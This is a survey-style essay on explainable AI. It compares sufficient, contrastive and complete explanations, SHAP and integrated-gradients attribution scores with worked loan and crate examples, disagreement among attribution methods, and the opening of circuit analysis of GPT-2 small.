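*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) uses logic to reach similar definitions. An *abductive explanation*, or sufficient explanation, is a minimal set of the input's feature values that guarantees the output whatever values the other features take. A *contrastive explanation* is a minimal set of features that we could change, leaving the rest alone, to get a different output.

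| | Applicant One | Applicant Two |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient explanations | {I, H} | {I, H} and {G} |
| Contrastive explanations | {I} and {H} | {I, G} and {H, G} |

The contrastive explanations are the same as the actual causes we found earlier. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that each row of the table determines the other. To overturn a decision, we have to change at least one feature in every set that would secure it, so a contrastive explanation must include at least one member of each sufficient explanation. For Applicant Two, it must include the guarantor and either the income or the history. The same reasoning works in reverse, so each explanation of one kind is a *minimal hitting set* of the explanations of the other kind.

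This holds only for complete lists. We learn much less from a single sufficient explanation. "You had sufficient income and a clean history" is correct for both applicants, but Applicant One would not get the loan if they lost their job, whereas Applicant Two still would.

Minimality doesn't settle which of the two sufficient explanations to give Applicant Two. We could choose the smaller one, but whether one is smaller depends on how the form is designed. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) calls a sufficient set *subset-minimal* if removing anything from it would make it insufficient, and *cardinally minimal* if no sufficient set has fewer members. Both of Applicant Two's sets are subset-minimal, but only {G} is cardinally minimal. If the lender recorded income and history in one field, as "passed our credit check", each explanation would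 cite one feature and both would be cardinally minimal.

Most methods look for a subset-minimal explanation by starting with all the features and dropping each one that proves unnecessary. As Refaeli and colleagues point out, the result can depend heavily on the order. If a program drops Applicant Two's guarantor first, it must keep both the income and the history. If it drops the income first, it can drop the history too, leaving only the guarantor. Both explanations are correct, but the applicant will hear only one, and which one depends on the order the program used rather than on how the model reached its decision.

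Which features an explanation must cite also depends on how far we let the inputs vary. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) defines sufficient explanations of a neural network's output over a range between a lower and an upper bound for each input. Suppose our lender counts anything from €30,000 as sufficient income, and we let Applicant One's €41,000 vary by no more than €5,000 either way. The income is then sufficient in every case we consider, so the clean history alone explains the approval. Many methods for neural networks cover only inputs close to the original, so their explanations may omit a feature only because it wasn't allowed to vary enough to change the output.

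### Which pixels make it a ladybug?

A photograph has far more features than a loan form, and each can take many values. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) simplify the problem by giving each pixel a variable with two values. If the variable is 1, the pixel keeps its original colour, and if it is 0, a masking value replaces that colour. They always used zero as the masking value in their experiments, and other choices could change the results. The output variable O is 1 if the classifier gives the partly masked image the same label as the original, and 0 if it doesn't. They treat the whole network as a single step from pixels to output.

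This causal model assumes that no pixel affects another. Chockler and Halpern suspected that pixels may be causally connected, and wanted explanations to take this into account. But *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) argues that the assumption is accurate, because covering part of a picture doesn't change the rest of it. That seems right for questions about the classifier. The spots and legs of a real ladybug have common causes, but the network receives an array of numbers, and we can change any of them separately.

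Kelly and Chockler then define several kinds of pixel set, each of them minimal:

- A *sufficient* explanation gets the original label when we mask everything else.
- A *necessary* explanation changes the label when we mask it and leave everything else visible.
- A *complete* explanation passes both tests.
- A *δ-complete* explanation is complete and, shown alone, also keeps at least a fraction δ of the classifier's original confidence in the label.
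- A *1-complete* explanation is complete and matches the original confidence exactly (in practice, to four decimal places). The pixels we have to add to a δ-complete explanation to get there are called *adjustment pixels*.

An explanation can meet the definition of "complete" and still omit something relevant. If masking a feature means setting it to 0, Applicant Two's income and guarantor are together sufficient, because the guarantor alone is. They are also necessary, because masking both leaves only the history, which is not sufficient alone. So {I, G} is a complete explanation, although it omits the history. By the same reasoning, {H, G} is complete, although it omits the income. Since income and history play exactly the same role in the model, we would have to combine the two explanations to mention everything that mattered.

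The paper's main theoretical result connects these definitions to the logical ones. Its sufficient explanations are exactly the abductive ones if a set of pixels must guarantee the label in *every* context and the contexts cover all possible inputs. Kelly and Chockler also prove that contrastive explanations are actual causes in models with this simple structure. The same lemma equates both with sets that are sufficient against a single masked background. That can't be right if we start from the original input, because for Applicant One {I, H} is sufficient while {I} is contrastive. The lemma holds only if we start from the fully masked image and ask what would have to change to produce the label.

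Kelly and Chockler's experiments masked pixels with a single value, so the equivalence with abductive explanations doesn't cover the sets they found. In one example, the network ResNet50 labelled a photograph "ladybug" with a confidence of 0.46, and a small set of the photograph's pixels on a blank background was enough to get the same label. When they added a few more pixels from the photograph (ten according to the caption, twenty according to the main text), the label changed to "eft", a young newt. The first set therefore didn't guarantee the label, even when more of the ladybug was visible.

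To find such sets, they use a program called ReX, which estimates how much each pixel contributes to the label and ranks the pixels by that estimate. It then works down the ranking, revealing pixels on a blank image and masking the same pixels in the photograph. It stops when the model gives the revealed pixels the original label with enough confidence and no longer gives that label to the masked photograph. Because ReX never goes back to try other combinations, the set may include unnecessary pixels.

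In Kelly and Chockler's tests on three networks (ResNet50, MobileNet and Swin_t) and three standard image collections, a sufficient explanation needed about 4% of the image on average, and a 1-complete explanation needed about 53%. They also replaced ReX's ranking with rankings from LIME and Grad-CAM, two popular tools that score parts of an image. LIME's sufficient explanations were larger, at about 14% of the image. Grad-CAM's averaged some 2,600 pixels on ResNet50 and more than 30,000 on Swin_t. With all three rankings, 1-complete explanations needed between 53% and 59% of the image.

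A photograph of a washbasin helps to explain the gap between 4% and 53%. ResNet50 recognised the washbasin with a confidence of 0.6. The sufficient explanation was tiny, but the network's confidence in it was only 0.04. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025), which also uses ReX, reports that sufficient sets sometimes have very low confidence. The δ-complete explanation had a confidence of about 0.76, and ReX had to add pixels until it had used 82% of the image to bring that down to 0.6. These adjustment pixels made the network less confident that it was looking at a washbasin, so it would be odd to cite them to explain the label. They help to explain why its confidence was exactly 0.6, which is a different question, as it was with the loan score of 0.83.

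The label a model gives after a complete explanation is masked can also be informative. When the pixels behind its "colobus monkey" label were masked, ResNet50 labelled the photograph "guenon", another kind of monkey, and Kelly and Chockler conclude that the model had used the muzzle to tell the two apart. The label for the washbasin image changed to "toilet seat". It is harder to learn from a picture that MobileNet had wrongly labelled "ox", where the label after masking was "moped".

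It isn't clear how often images are overdetermined in the way Applicant Two's approval was. Chockler and Halpern say images usually have more than one explanation. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) reports that ReX can look for several, but that multiple explanations did not occur in the paper's datasets.

### Two other meanings of "minimally complete"

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, use "complete" in another sense. Their method is meant to explain the actions of agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. It starts from a hand-drawn graph of how the variables in the agent's environment affect one another and which actions cause those effects. It then learns the equations for those effects from the agent's experience.

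A complete explanation of an action follows the causal chain from the variable that the action directly affects to the rewards. A *minimally complete* explanation keeps only the first variable, the reward and the variable just before the reward. If the chain runs from a through b and c to the reward d, the explanation leaves out b. For example, an agent for the strategy game StarCraft II built supply depots when it could have built barracks. The explanation generated for this choice was that more depots were desirable because the goal was to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

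This explains an action by what it leads to. The destroyed buildings come after the decision to build depots, so they can't be among its actual causes. We often explain human actions by their goals, and Madumal and colleagues draw on psychological research about such explanations. But using this kind of explanation for a trained network assumes that the graph captures what drives the network's choice of action. They tested this assumption by using the learned equations to predict the agent's next move. The predictions were right about 95% of the time in StarCraft II, but only about 57% of the time for a simulated two-legged walker.

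The method also doesn't check whether the links it keeps are the important ones. It shortens every chain by position, so if the surprising step is in the middle, the explanation omits it. Madumal and colleagues chose this rule because they assumed no knowledge of what the listener already knew, and they accept that other rules are possible. They tested the explanations in a study with 120 participants.

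*Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (Woods, Ryan and Alexander, 2026) adopts the phrase but applies it to the network's own calculations. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If the sum is positive, the unit is on and outputs the sum; otherwise it is off and outputs 0. As long as no unit switches, the network is a linear function of its input. The possible inputs therefore divide into regions, one for each pattern of on and off units, with boundaries given by linear inequalities.

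To explain an output, the method does the following:

1. Run the network on the input and record which units are on.
2. Write down one inequality for each unit, saying that it stays on or stays off.
3. Add inequalities saying that the chosen output scores higher than every other.
4. Remove each inequality that the others already imply. A standard technique, linear programming, can check this by finding out how far the other inequalities would let us go.

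The minimally complete explanation consists of the inequalities that remain after the redundant ones are removed. For example, let x be an applicant's income in tens of thousands of euros, and suppose a network has three units, max(0, x − 1), max(0, x − 2) and max(0, x − 10). It approves the loan if their sum is at least 3. For an income of €41,000, x is 4.1, so the first two units are on and the third is off. The units stay in these states when x > 1, x > 2 and x ≤ 10. In this region the sum is 2x − 3, so approval requires x ≥ 3. That makes the first two inequalities redundant, leaving 3 ≤ x ≤ 10. The explanation is that the applicant earns between €30,000 and €100,000.

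But the network would also approve someone who earned €110,000. The upper limit exists only because the third unit switches on there, and the approval doesn't depend on the limit. So the method removes what we don't need to describe the region, but what remains may include things that made no difference to the output. Strevens would delete the upper limit, and so would anyone looking for a sufficient explanation.

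To answer "why not?" questions, Woods and colleagues search for the nearest region where the other output is possible, switching one unit, then two, and so on. They then report the inequalities that separate the two regions. They measure nearness by the number of units switched, which may not match how much an applicant would have to change.

Woods and colleagues describe these explanations as exact, and the explanations are exact about the region. They also admit that the explanations are arguably not very satisfying, because there can be many inequalities and each may involve every input. So far the method covers only simple layered ReLU networks, and they have not tested it with users.

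### What it costs to find them

| Explanation | Minimal over | Complete with respect to | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual cause | Variables to change | Makes no claim to be complete | NP-complete to check a single variable |
| Sufficient explanation | Feature values | Every input in a stated range | Checking one set is NP-hard for general networks |
| Complete set of pixels | Pixels | The original image and one masked background | Exact version intractable; approximation takes about 6 to 16 seconds per image |
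| Shortened causal chain | Nothing (a fixed rule drops the middle) | A graph drawn by hand | One search through the graph |
| Reduced ReLU constraints | Linear inequalities | One region of the network | One linear program per inequality for "why"; exponential at worst for "why not" |

Every known method for solving an NP-hard problem takes a very long time in the worst cases. Finding the *smallest* sufficient explanation is harder still. Refaeli and colleagues explain that, for a general neural network, it can require exponentially many NP-hard checks.

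The problem is much easier if features contribute separately. In a neural additive model, one small network handles each feature, and the model adds up the networks' outputs. Our loan rule can take this form, since it approves exactly when I + H + 2G − 2 is at least 0. Applicant Two's total is 2. Losing either the income or the history would lower it by 1, and losing the guarantor would lower it by 2. We can find the smallest explanation without trying different combinations, by setting aside the features with the smallest effects first, for as long as the total can't fall below 0. Here we can set aside the income and the history, which leaves the guarantor.

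This shortcut fails once features interact. Refaeli and colleagues prove that the problem can be as hard as for general networks even if each term in the sum involves only a small, fixed number of features. They avoid this difficulty either by restricting the problem to cases where few of the terms overlap or by using a stricter test of sufficiency. The stricter test lets a feature take different values in different terms at the same time, which is impossible for a real input, so the resulting explanations are still sufficient but may cite more features than they need to.

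*FAME* (2026) also gives up some precision for speed. Exact verification does not scale to large networks, so *FAME* overestimates the range of outputs a network could produce. If even the overestimated range contains no other label, we can safely leave a feature out. Otherwise, the explanation may cite an irrelevant feature only because the estimate was too loose.

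## What do attribution scores measure?

A sufficient explanation of Applicant One's loan approval lists income and credit history, but not how much each contributed. For an image with thousands of pixels, there are also too many sufficient sets for anyone to read. An *attribution method* instead gives each feature a number, which people usually interpret as the feature's importance to the output.

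Early saliency maps scored each pixel of an image by its gradient, which is how fast the output changes when the pixel changes slightly. LIME, released in 2016, runs the model on many altered copies of an input and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, computes its scores using a method from game theory. It has become the most popular of these tools and the most criticized.

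### Sharing out the output

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how a group should divide its winnings when the members contribute unequally and depend on one another. Let N be a set of n players, and let v(S) be what the players in a smaller group S could win by themselves. The *Shapley value* of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group S that doesn't contain i. The second bracket is the difference that i makes by joining S. The first is the probability of finding exactly the members of S already there when i arrives, if the players arrive in random order. So the Shapley value is the average difference a player makes, taken over all possible orders of arrival.

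Shapley proved that only this division satisfies four axioms, which *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) lists:

- **Efficiency.** The values add up to v(N) − v(∅), the winnings of the whole group minus the winnings with no players.
- **Symmetry.** Two players who make the same difference to every group get the same value.
- **Null player.** A player who never makes a difference gets zero.
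- **Linearity.** If we add two games together, each player's values add up too.

To score a model's features, we treat them as the players and the output as the winnings. Efficiency then requires the scores to sum to the change in output between knowing none of the features and knowing all of them. Neural network researchers usually call this axiom *completeness*, which is unrelated to the complete sets of pixels that Kelly and Chockler look for. The axiom constrains only the sum of the scores, so a method that gave the whole change to one feature picked at random would satisfy it.

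The axioms fix the scores only after we have chosen v. A model needs a value for every input, so we have to decide what to substitute for the features outside S. SHAP defines v(S) as the model's mean output when the features in S have their actual values and the others vary. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, calls v "often the most consequential modelling choice" and traces much of the disagreement over scores to it.

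### Scores for Applicant One

Applicant One has sufficient income and a clean history but no guarantor. Suppose we draw each absent feature independently, with 0 and 1 equally likely. The averages are:

| Features we know | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 5/8 |
| Income | 3/4 |
| History | 3/4 |
| No guarantor | 1/4 |
| Income and history | 1 |
| Income and no guarantor | 1/2 |
| History and no guarantor | 1/2 |
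| All three | 1 |

The model approves five of the eight possible forms, so the average starts at 5/8. It ends at 1, so the scores must add up to the difference, 3/8.

Income comes first in a third of the orders, and then it raises the average from 5/8 to 3/4. In a sixth of them it comes after history alone and raises the average from 3/4 to 1. In another sixth it comes after the missing guarantor alone and raises the average from 1/4 to 1/2. In the remaining third it comes last and raises the average from 1/2 to 1. Its score is therefore

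(1/3 × 1/8) + (1/6 × 1/4) + (1/6 × 1/4) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 7/24.

History plays the same role and also gets 7/24. Learning that there is no guarantor lowers the average unless we already know both income and history, and the guarantor feature gets −5/24. Postcode never changes the average, so it gets 0. The scores sum to 9/24, or 3/8.

The same calculation for Applicant Two, who has all three features, gives income and history 1/12 each and the guarantor 5/24. By these scores, the guarantor mattered most, which is reasonable. But unlike a list of sufficient sets, the scores don't show that the applicant could lose any one of the three features and still get the loan.

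### Should the missing guarantor count?

Applicant One's only minimal sufficient set is income and history, yet the missing guarantor's score is more than two thirds the size of income's.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) argues that a feature irrelevant to a prediction should score zero, and that Shapley scores can mislead people because they don't guarantee this. It calls a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. An irrelevant feature also doesn't belong to any minimal set of changes that would reverse the prediction, because of the hitting-set relation between the two kinds of explanation.

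The guarantor is a mild example, since income and history still score higher. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a more serious one, a model with two yes-or-no features. If the first is 1, the output is always 1. If the first is 0, the output is −1/2 when the second is 0 and 3/2 when the second is 1. For the input (1, 1), the first feature guarantees the output of 1, yet its score is 0, while the second feature's is 1/4.

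The first feature's score is zero because it is the average of a gain and a loss of equal size. Before we know either feature, the average output is 3/4. If we learn the first feature first, the average rises to 1, a gain of 1/4. If we learn the second feature first, the average rises to 5/4, and learning the first feature then lowers it to 1, a loss of 1/4.

Such cases also occur in published models. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva checked every possible input to two published decision trees, one for diagnosing an illness from its symptoms and one for judging whether a fruit is ripe. At least one irrelevant feature had a score larger in absolute value than that of a relevant feature on 151 of 768 inputs to the first tree and 82 of 486 inputs to the second. These counts weight every input equally, so we can't infer from them how often the problem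 would affect real patients.

The scores can also be read as explaining why Applicant One's form got a 1 when the average form gets 5/8. Lacking a guarantor lowers a form's chances, so its negative score is correct. A loan officer might say that the model approved the application because of the income and the history, *despite* the missing guarantor. The missing guarantor was also relevant under Woodward's conditions.

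Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate the reply that the two approaches measure different things. They answer that they can't think of any meaning for the scores that wouldn't mislead decision-makers, and that earlier researchers had promised a score of zero for any feature with "no influence" on the prediction. This answer fails for the guarantor. Its score can sensibly mean that the model reached its decision despite the guarantor, and because the model uses the guarantor field, the null player axiom doesn't require a score of zero.

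The answer is more convincing for the two-feature model. Zero is the correct average of +1/4 and −1/4, but it's hard to think of anyone who wants to know that average. A person who sees a score of 0 will conclude that the feature didn't matter, even though it determined the output. The scores are correct as averages, but calling them "importance" is misleading.

The critics no longer want to abandon Shapley's formula. In *The Explanation Game* (2025), Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé blame the choice of v and propose setting v(S) to 1 if the features in S are sufficient for the output and 0 otherwise. Applicant One's income and history then get 1/2 each and the guarantor gets 0. For Applicant Two, income and history get 1/6 each and the guarantor gets 2/3. Every feature outside the minimal sufficient sets scores zero, as the critics wanted. But these scores can't show that an output occurred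 despite a feature, so Applicant One would not learn that lacking a guarantor had counted against the application.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the feature rankings from their own tool, nuSHAP, with SHAP's on ten tabular datasets and a collection of handwritten digits. They measured how much the top-ranked features overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0 for the digits but about 0.7 or more for two of the tables, so their claim of "essentially no correlation" between the tools seems too strong. For complex models, nuSHAP checks sufficiency only against a sample of inputs, so a set of features that passes may fail on other inputs. SHAP's scores are also approximate. When Huang and Marques-Silva computed exact Shapley values for small models, SHAP's ranking of the features almost never matched the exact one.

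### A postcode the model never reads

So far we have drawn the absent features independently, but real features are correlated. Suppose everyone with sufficient income lives in a good district and nobody else does, so postcode and income are perfectly correlated. The lender scores postcode along with the other features, although the model still doesn't use it.

We could go on drawing absent features without regard to the ones we know. This gives *interventional* scores, which some researchers call marginal. Or we could average only over people who share the known values, which gives *conditional* (or observational) scores. For Applicant One the two versions are:

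| Feature | Interventional score | Conditional score |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 28/96 | 11/96 |
| Postcode | 0 | 11/96 |
| History | 28/96 | 31/96 |
| Guarantor | −20/96 | −17/96 |

Both columns sum to 36/96, or 3/8. In the conditional version, anyone who knows the postcode also knows the income. Whichever of the two comes first in an order gets all the credit and the other gets none, so on average they split it equally. The scores for history and guarantor also change, although the model is the same.

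Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider an even simpler model that outputs its first input and ignores the second, which is always a copy of the first. The conditional version gives the ignored input a nonzero score. This doesn't violate the null player axiom, because the axiom applies to v, not to the model, and knowing the copy changes the conditional average.

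Janzing and colleagues conclude that conditional scores are wrong for explaining a model. They distinguish a person's real features from the numbers entered into the algorithm. A person's income and address may affect each other, but typing a different postcode into a form doesn't change the number in the income field. To measure an entry's effect on the output, we should therefore leave the distribution of the other entries unchanged. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional averages and used interventional ones only as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation, not the definition, was correct, and that researchers who tried to "improve" it were making the tool worse.

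Suppose a second loan model uses postcode where the first uses income, and is otherwise the same. The two models make the same decision about every real applicant and have the same conditional scores. The interventional scores are 7/24 for income and 0 for postcode in the first model, and the reverse in the second. An auditor who has to find out whether a lender's model uses postcode therefore needs the interventional scores.

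Interventional scores, on the other hand, depend on the model's outputs for inputs that never occur. Here, those inputs are people with insufficient income who live in good districts. In a medical model that records both sex and pregnancy, they would include pregnant men. The output for a pregnant man is a fact about the network, but the network was never trained on such cases, so the output need not be sensible and may reveal little about how the network handles actual patients.

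Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between interventional and conditional scores depends on what the scores are for. Interventional scores are true to the model, and conditional scores are true to the data. Their example is a linear model, trained on a health survey of 25,535 people, that predicts whether someone will die within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist size but not body mass index. Interventional scores gave body mass index no credit, whereas conditional scores gave it some and reduced the credit given to the other features.

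In one experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict whether borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by score, set the features to their average values one at a time, and measured how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much faster with the interventional ranking. But in a linear model, a feature's interventional score is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), its coefficient times its distance from the average. Setting the feature to its average changes the prediction by exactly this amount, so the interventional ranking was bound to do better on this test.

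The other experiment used data on gene activity in leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues simulated each patient's response to a drug by adding up the activity of 40 genes, chosen at random from 1,000, plus some noise. They trained a sparse linear model, which tends to put weight on one gene from a correlated group and none on the rest. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes, because genes the model left out could still receive a score. When they switched to a model that spreads its weight across correlated genes, the interventional scores were also spread across those genes. A scientist looking for the genes that affect drug response could therefore change the model instead of the type of score.

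Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, thinks the dispute should be "dissolved (rather than resolved)" because the two sides are asking different questions. He imagines that an algorithm diagnoses a patient, Jack, with a rare disease although Jack has no symptoms. If Jack suspects the algorithm of discriminating against him, his question is about the algorithm, and interventional scores are appropriate. If his doctor trusts the diagnosis and wants to know what is happening in Jack's body, Watson recommends conditional scores.

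This is right about the algorithm, but conditional scores don't by themselves answer the doctor's question, because they measure association. Suppose people with good incomes move to good districts. Changing someone's address would then not change their income, so postcode should get no credit, even in an account of the world outside the model. If instead living in a good district helped people find better jobs, postcode should get some credit. The conditional score is 11/96 in both cases. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers scores that account for what causes what. When two features are correlated only because of a common cause, these scores equal the interventional ones, and when two features influence each other, they equal the conditional ones. Using them requires causal knowledge that the data alone may not supply.

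Researchers still haven't settled on a convention. In February 2026, *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* reported that the interventional version dominates recent work and the most common software. In the same month, *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* reported that the conditional version "has become standard". A user who sees a chart labeled only "SHAP" may not know which version it shows. There is a better case for using the interventional version to explain why a model gave a particular output, and Chen and colleagues also prefer it for most such uses.

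### Useful features that predict nothing alone

Postcode is correlated with approval, but the model doesn't use it. A model can also use a feature that is uncorrelated with the correct answer. Suppose a model estimates the weight of a crate's contents from the weight of the full crate and the weight of the crate when empty. If heavy crates are no more likely than light ones to have heavy contents, the empty weight alone doesn't help predict the weight of the contents. But the best model subtracts the empty weight from the full weight. Statisticians call a feature like this a *suppressor variable*, because it removes unwanted variation from another feature.

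*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives the general form. Let x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s is the quantity we want and d is a disturbance. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers s exactly, with weights of 1 and −1. Anyone who read the weights as importance would conclude that the two inputs matter equally, although x₂ contains only the disturbance.

Shapley scores don't avoid this. Suppose contents and empty crates both weigh 10 kg on average, and a 12 kg crate holds 10 kg of contents. The estimate is 10 kg, the same as the average, but the interventional scores are +2 for the full weight and −2 for the empty weight. Conditional scores are supposed to be true to the data, but they also give the empty weight a score. If the weights of the contents and crates are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, the conditional scores are +0.5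 for the full weight and −0.5 for the empty weight.

Stefan Haufe, Rick Wilming and their colleagues treat nonzero scores for suppressor variables as mistakes. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), they count a feature as important only if it is statistically dependent on the quantity the model predicts. They generated data in which they knew which features met this condition, and found that many popular methods performed poorly when the data included suppressors. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), they derived exact formulas for a problem with two features and showed that several methods could not give the suppressor a score of zero when the features were correlated.

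*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) raises the practical worry that people use attribution scores to learn about the world. A doctor might take a high score as evidence that a measurement is related to a disease, when the model only uses it to correct another measurement. Advice about what to change can go wrong in the same way. Entering a lower weight for the empty crate raises the estimated weight of its contents without adding anything to the crate.

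Whether the score is a mistake depends on what is being explained. The estimate would have been different if someone had entered another number for the empty weight, so the empty weight is causally relevant to the model's output, and an explanation of that output may have to cite it. It is fair to call the score a "false positive" only if the score is supposed to be about the contents. Even then, the definition that Haufe and Wilming's group uses seems too narrow, because the empty weight, though uninformative alone, is very informative to someone who already knows the full weight.

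### Scores from gradients

Shapley values become expensive with many features, because the number of possible orders grows so fast. *Integrated gradients*, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced for neural networks, needs far fewer runs. It compares the input x with a single baseline input x′, such as a black image. The score of feature i is

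IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

where F is the network's output. As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input. The integral is the average gradient for feature i along the way, and the method multiplies it by the total change in that feature. Between 20 and 300 gradient calculations are usually enough.

Older saliency maps use only the gradient at the input itself, which can be misleading. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a saliency map gives x a score of 0, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output. Along the line from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 1/2. Integrated gradients multiplies this average by 2, the change in x, and gives x a score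 of 1, the whole change in the output.

Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, which means its scores sum to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the model's output on the input x and on a baseline x′. Like Shapley scores, they depend only on the function a network computes, not on how the network computes it. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that a set of axioms uniquely identifies their method, as Shapley's axioms do for Shapley scores. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) supplied four sets of axioms that each uniquely identify the method.

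Even so, two methods with good axioms can disagree about a simple function. Suppose the output is the smaller of two numbers, and it rises from 0 to 1 as they go from a baseline of (0, 0) to an input of (1, 3). The first number is always the smaller one on the straight line between these points, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. Shapley's method changes one number at a time. Changing either number alone leaves the output at 0, so each gets 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that it seems "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

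In images, the factor (xᵢ − xᵢ′) gives a bright pixel a larger score than a dark one with the same average gradient when the baseline is black. This may partly explain a finding in *Feature salience* (2026), which tested attribution methods on images with watermarks. A watermark's visibility affected the importance that the methods gave it much more than its being informative for the task did. Whether the model was trained with an informative or an uninformative watermark explained at most 3% of the variation in the watermark's importance. When the researchers inverted the colours, so that watermarks made pixels darker, most methods gave the watermarked areas less importance instead of more.

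### When methods disagree

People who use these tools often run into such differences. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They cared whether the methods agreed on the top features, their order and their signs, but not whether the scores matched, since nearly all of them thought that scores from different methods aren't directly comparable.

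Krishna and colleagues then measured how often this happens. They applied six methods (LIME, a version of SHAP, integrated gradients and three other gradient methods) to models trained on criminal records, credit applications, news articles and photographs. For each pair of methods, they calculated the share of top features the two had in common, the share that also matched in rank or sign, and the correlation between the full rankings.

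- **Criminal records.** For a neural network with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for multiple defendants.
- **News articles.** Among the top 11 words, most pairs put fewer than 10% in the same position.
- **Photographs.** LIME and SHAP, which scored large patches of each image, had a rank correlation of about 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored single pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

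Some of these measures can overstate agreement. On the criminal records, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five features out of seven. Any two such lists must share at least three features, so even methods that ranked features at random would seem to agree fairly well on the top five.

The pattern of agreement suggests that much of the conflict arises because the methods measure different things. On the criminal records, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with a method that multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, but agreement between the two groups was poor. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad measure how the output would respond to a small change in a feature, whereas the other two estimate how much the feature's actual value contributed. A feature with a steep gradient and a value close to zero can therefore correctly get a high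 score from the first group and a low score from the second. This can't account for every disagreement, because methods may also approximate badly or give unstable results.

Users mostly have no good way to tell these cases apart. Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which they would rely on. In 68% of responses, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. According to the paper, in 86% of responses participants either resolved disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve them.

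Scores can also differ because the models differ. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared models on 24 datasets and found that models with the same predictions could get substantially different scores. Models of the same type, such as two based on decision trees, tended to get similar scores, while a tree and a linear model often didn't. This needn't count against the scoring method, because exact Shapley scores with the same v depend only on the model's function and the distribution of inputs. If such scores differ, the models must behave differently on some inputs. For example, the two loan models that read income and postcode agree about every real applicant, but would disagree about someone with a good income in a poor district.

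## Which internal parts of a network must be cited, and is there one right answer?

Attribution scores for input features don't show how a network reached an output. To find that out, researchers usually look for a *circuit*, a part of the computation graph that produces a given behaviour. Circuits describe behaviour across a whole class of inputs, but people also use them to explain single outputs.

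### A circuit for completing a sentence

The best-known circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. A language model reads a text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right next word is "Mary". On more than 100,000 sentences like this, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average.

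GPT-2 small has 12 layers. Each contains 12 *attention heads*, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP, which is a block of ordinary neurons. Every component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and later components read from it. Wang and colleagues searched for the important heads by patching:

1. Run the model on the original sentence, and on a version with three unrelated names.
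2. Run the original sentence again, but give one head the output it had on the other version.
3. Let this change reach only chosen parts of the network, such as the final logits, while the other heads keep their original outputs.
4. Measure how much the right name's lead shrinks.

The researchers began at the output and worked backwards. A few late attention heads, the "name movers", copy a name from the sentence to the output. Earlier heads steer the name movers away from the name that occurs twice, and still earlier heads detect the repetition. The whole circuit has 26 heads and carries out a simple procedure: find the names, discard the repeated one and output the one that is left.

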